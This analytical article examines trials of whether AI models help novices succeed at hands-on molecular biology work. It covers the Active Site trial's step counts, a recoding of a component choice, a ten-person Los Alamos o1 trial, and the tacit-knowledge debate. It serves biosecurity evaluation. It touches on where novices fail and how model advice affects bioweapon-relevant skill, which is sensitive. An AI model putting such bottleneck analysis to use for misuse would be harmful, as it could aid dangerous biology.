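Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that a novice with models would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62, a range called the credible interval. The upper limit is the more informative one because it implies that a very large average gain from these models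 is unlikely.

The same analysis gives a 1.32-fold gain for completing all three core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). A 1.4-fold gain at each of three independent tasks would multiply to a nearly threefold gain. The overall gain is smaller than that probably in part because the model group did worse at task B.

### Ahead at almost every step

Hong and colleagues also divided the core and extension tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of task B. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plainer account of the trial, gives the count as 16 out of 17.

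A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so one early advantage can produce a lead at every later step until something offsets it.

Suppose two groups of 100 people try to build radios, one with help from a model and one without. In the group with the model, 80 people get as far as tuning the circuit, compared with 50 in the other group. But the model gives bad advice about tuning, so only one in eight of its users who reach that step succeed, compared with one in five in the other group. Both groups end up with ten working radios, despite the model group's earlier lead.

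Task B followed a similar pattern. In the model group, 22 people reached a milestone near the end and 12 finished, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet group. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the reversal, but they show how a lead can disappear at the last step.

The model group's gains were also spread over different people. In that group, 12 people passed task B and 14 passed task C, but only four passed all three core tasks. In the internet group, 14 passed task B and nine passed task C, yet five passed all three. A project needs one person or team to complete every step, and a group's success rate at each step doesn't show whether the same people are succeeding.

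If the three tasks are treated as independent, the product formula multiplies each group's success rates and predicts that 1.5 people in the model group and 0.9 in the internet group would finish all three. Both predictions are far too low because people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. The formula also predicts more finishers in the model group, when the internet group actually had more.

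Active Site's own explanation is mostly chance. When only about 6 per cent of people finish, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Success rates are higher on single tasks and steps, which makes differences easier to detect, but Active Site acknowledges that these measures show less directly whether someone can complete the whole process.

The count also depends on where the researchers place the steps. Before the trial, they named one milestone for each task. Ten people in each group reached the milestone for task C. The 22-step breakdown used an easier intermediate point for that task, and the model group was ahead at that point.

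Hong and colleagues argue that progress matters even if people do not finish, because someone who gets further may be more likely to succeed eventually. This argument is reasonable if the person can overcome the remaining obstacle with practice, but less so if the obstacle is a wrong choice that they cannot detect.

### A wrong choice that the step count missed

Before starting the hands-on work in task B, participants had to choose the right combination of components from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that models would raise success at task B from 59 to 86 per cent, the largest gain they assumed for any core task. Instead, it was the only task at which the model group did worse.

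In the original records, 60 of the 77 people with models had asked for materials for task B, and the researchers had coded 56 of them as asking for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. This suggested that nearly everyone who asked had known what to do, but most had lacked the skill to do it.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND then went through the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many people coded as correct had asked for several components, of which the right ones were only a few. Their notebooks showed that they often went on to use the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recoded everyone by what they had used in their last attempt:

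| People in the model group | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right combination | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | – | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on stage | 21% | 41% |

Under the original coding, 93 per cent of those who asked for materials had got past the choice, compared with 48 per cent when judged by the notebooks. The original measure gave credit to anyone whose request included the right answer, even if they had not worked out which part of the request was right, so someone who asked for every option would also have received credit.

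The correction changes what the obstacle appears to be. In the first set of figures, four out of five people who were ready for the hands-on work failed at it. The corrected figures show that more than half of the failures among people who asked for materials involved a choice that could not have worked, however skilled the person was.

Rodriguez and colleagues give 41 per cent as an upper figure because nobody can know whether the other 31 people would have managed the hands-on work if they had made the right choice. If they had succeeded at the same rate as those who did choose correctly, about 25 people would have completed task B instead of 12. If they had all failed the hands-on work anyway, the number would have stayed at 12.

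The true figure probably lies between these limits. People who chose correctly may have been more careful in the laboratory, so their success rate may overstate how often the others would have succeeded with the right choice. Using the last attempt could also exaggerate the importance of the choice. Someone who started with the right combination, spoiled the work and then switched to a wrong combination would count as having chosen wrongly.

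The effect on the whole process could still have been large. A third of the people in the model group who passed task B passed all three core tasks. If 25 people had passed task B and the same proportion had finished, about eight would have passed all three, which is 11 per cent of the group instead of 5. By this rough calculation, one decision could have influenced the final result as much as everything else the models helped with.

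The recoded figures cover only people who had models. They explain why many of those people failed, but not whether the models helped more with this choice than the internet did. Answering that would require recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way. If the internet group chose wrongly just as often, better advice from a model could have produced uplift that the trial did not find. If it chose correctly more often, the models' advice may have done harm.

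The case also differs from the missing pedal fact in the bicycle example, because participants had all the information they needed to make the choice but had to analyse it. A test of a model's factual recall in the subject could therefore have missed the weakness, and removing such facts from a model might not remove its ability to do the analysis.

### Better advice from newer models

The models were partly at fault. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often recommended the wrong materials for task B. People with models made their first request sooner than people without them, but did not make a correct request any sooner. A model that helps people make a wrong decision faster can therefore improve recorded progress without improving the outcome.

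The SecureBio and RAND researchers found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models had made. The newer models also handled poorly written questions much better, which matters because novices often don't know what information to give a model. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that a new trial could find more uplift, because the retest measured the quality of advice and did not put new participants in a laboratory.

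The change affects how to interpret the 2025 result. If a wrong choice caused many of the failures, better advice on that one choice could make a model much more useful to novices, even if its average score on biology questions hardly changed. Better advice would have made little difference if poor hand skills had caused all the failures.

It is less clear how much of the better advice people would use. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models usually scored lower than the models did alone. In the laboratory trial, participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to pass task A. Participants with models lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

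A new laboratory trial would answer the question better than a retest, but it would take a long time. METR (2026) reports that four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, and that a shortage of capable staff, especially people who can run the operation, is a bigger obstacle than money. Developers have since released several generations of models, so a laboratory result can be out of date by publication.

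Retesting newer models at the points where people failed is a useful compromise. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports on a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, recommends almost the same approach. It proposes running a few large trials, finding where and how AI helps or fails, and turning those points into tests for every new model. The tests would be only as accurate as the records from the original trial, as the miscoded choice shows.

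### Ten people at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience for a standard three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. Anyone who failed could try a second time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives these results:

| | With o1 (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
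|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 | 2 |

The o1 users did better, but the trial was far too small to settle whether the model helped. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a lead at least as large as their first-attempt lead about one time in four. By the end of the trial, the groups' results differed by only one person.

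In each group, one person completed every stage but did not have a confirmed product. If success had been measured by completed stages, both would have counted as successes. As with the choice in task B, they would have met the criterion without achieving the result.

The trial also cannot show what the participants would have done alone, because experts helped anyone who got stuck. This help was sensible, since people who failed on the first day would otherwise have provided no information about the third. But it weakened the comparison by removing some of the obstacles that a model might have helped with.

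For future trials, the researchers recommend dividing the procedure into segments that everyone can start, even after failing the previous one. Each segment would then have its own success rate, measured across all participants. In the Active Site trial, only people who had passed task A could attempt task C, so the results for task C are weak evidence of how the others would have done.

Testing each segment separately would make it easier to find where people fail, but it would not replace a test of the whole process, because people who start each segment with correct materials are not affected by their own earlier mistakes. A trial could use both designs, with some participants working from start to finish and others starting at different points.

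The Los Alamos researchers also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for improvement. The Active Site trial used such a task, and about 93 per cent of its internet group failed to finish. But only four people finished in one group and five in the other, too few to compare reliably. A task this hard needs either many more participants or a good measure of partial progress.

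Observing people at work was as informative as scoring them, and it revealed two problems that an average of biology knowledge would not. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 did not make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

Few other hands-on trials have been run. Hong and colleagues refer to earlier laboratory work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and describe existing studies as rare and either small or short. The Active Site trial remains the largest and longest public one.

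### How hard is hands-on skill to learn?

When Active Site published its results, some people took them as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The recoded notebooks support the second view, but only for one choice in one task, so they do not settle the wider dispute.

The Los Alamos paper opens with the first view, that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Olvera likewise considers judgement scarcer than written instructions. If this view is right, removing facts from a model would do little, because a lack of facts is not what stops people.

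People who hold this view also cite the history of weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that lack of expertise and poor organisation held back governments and terrorists, even when they had money and materials. A common example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had substantial funds and members with scientific training, but whose attempted biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known deaths.

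SecureBio's scientists responded in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). They object that people use "tacit knowledge" as a single term for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They distinguish between knowledge that experts could write down but usually don't, skill that the body learns by practice, and knowledge that a group shares through working together. To judge risk, they think it is more useful to ask whether a harmful result requires the skill and how long the skill takes to acquire.

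Laboratory skills range from routine work to expert judgement. By one estimate, a novice can learn simple manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. The same estimate gives weeks to months for learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures, and years for learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes. Similarly, a person can learn to change a bicycle tyre in an afternoon but may need years of practice to find the cause of an unfamiliar noise.

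Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills, which many people already have. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition in engineering biological systems. Most of these people had teachers, however, so these figures are not evidence of how quickly someone could learn alone.

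The Active Site trial provides better evidence on that point, and it partly supports each side. More than half of the internet group passed task A in eight weeks without a teacher or a model. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that task A would be hard because people normally learn its skills from a mentor. But fewer than a fifth of either group passed task B or task C, so eight weeks was not enough for most people to become competent at every task.

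Even that low success rate is hard to attribute to a lack of hands-on skill. In task B, about half of the participants with model access who requested materials used a combination or method that could not work. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for task C, so its failures could reflect poor technique, wrong choices or a late start, since many participants ran out of time on task A before they could begin task C.

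The history can also be read in more than one way. When a programme with trained scientists fails, lack of basic laboratory skill is an unlikely cause, because they would have learned it as students. The failures are better evidence that expert judgement and organisation matter. Jia and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Turner (2026) in *October 2026 links*, go further and say that history shows laboratory skills did not hold back novice attempts. Neither conclusion is secure, because there have been few attempts and outsiders know little about most of them.

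In the same passage, Jia and colleagues say that learning basic skills would not immediately equip anyone to make a weapon. Their disagreement with the sceptics is therefore narrower than the title of their article suggests. Both sides accept that some expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether someone who wants to cause harm needs it. Public evidence cannot resolve this, because doing so would require comparing specific routes to a weapon.

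A barrier can also be real even if AI does not lower it. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone work may teach a skill better than reading about it, but videos are available to everyone, so they add nothing to uplift. Models that could watch a user and correct mistakes might lower this barrier.

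Machines could also take over some of the laboratory work, so a user would need less skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments and direct the equipment that performs them. But people built the system, prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures, and its experiments did not involve cells or animals. Turner notes that the AutoDNA study does not show that a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

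### Novices and experts

These trials test novices on the assumption that the danger comes from giving many more people an ability that few now have. One objection is that experts are the greater concern. Someone with a doctorate in biology already has most of the hands-on skill, can recognise bad advice, and may need help with only one difficult problem. A model that helps novices only a little could be enough for that person.

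Sandberg and Nelson's risk-chain model gives this objection some support, because a long series of difficult steps favours capable actors even when there are few of them. Hong and colleagues also suggest that experts get more from AI models because they know what to ask and can check the answers. They contrast their result with studies in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster.

Expert uplift would be harder to measure. Both groups would do well on a routine task. If the task were at the limit of their ability, few people would finish it, and the trial would have the same problem of small numbers as Active Site's. Experts also differ greatly in what they know, so a comparison would need many of them, and each would have to spend weeks or months on it. Active Site says future trials could include PhD-level researchers.

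Because bottlenecks depend on the user, a trial with experts might also need a different measure of knowledge removal. Experts are more likely to be held back by an unsolved problem, a decision outside their speciality or the time needed to test alternatives than by not knowing a basic fact.

Anthropic's September 2026 report of five cases involving scientists has made this objection more prominent. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese-language article, also mentions that Anthropic acknowledged users had asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. It adds that many scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient.

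Cases like these can show that some of the requests that worry a developer come from trained people, but they do not measure uplift because there is no comparison group. Five cases are also too few to estimate how common such requests are, and the number found depends on how a company searches for them. Scientists have more legitimate reasons than most people to ask about dangerous biology, so a developer has to judge their intentions as well as their questions.

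Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat of the Active Site trial found fivefold uplift for novices. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if much of the danger comes from people who are not novices, or if obstacles outside the laboratory would still stop most novices. The trial did not test those obstacles, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants work on each task separately.
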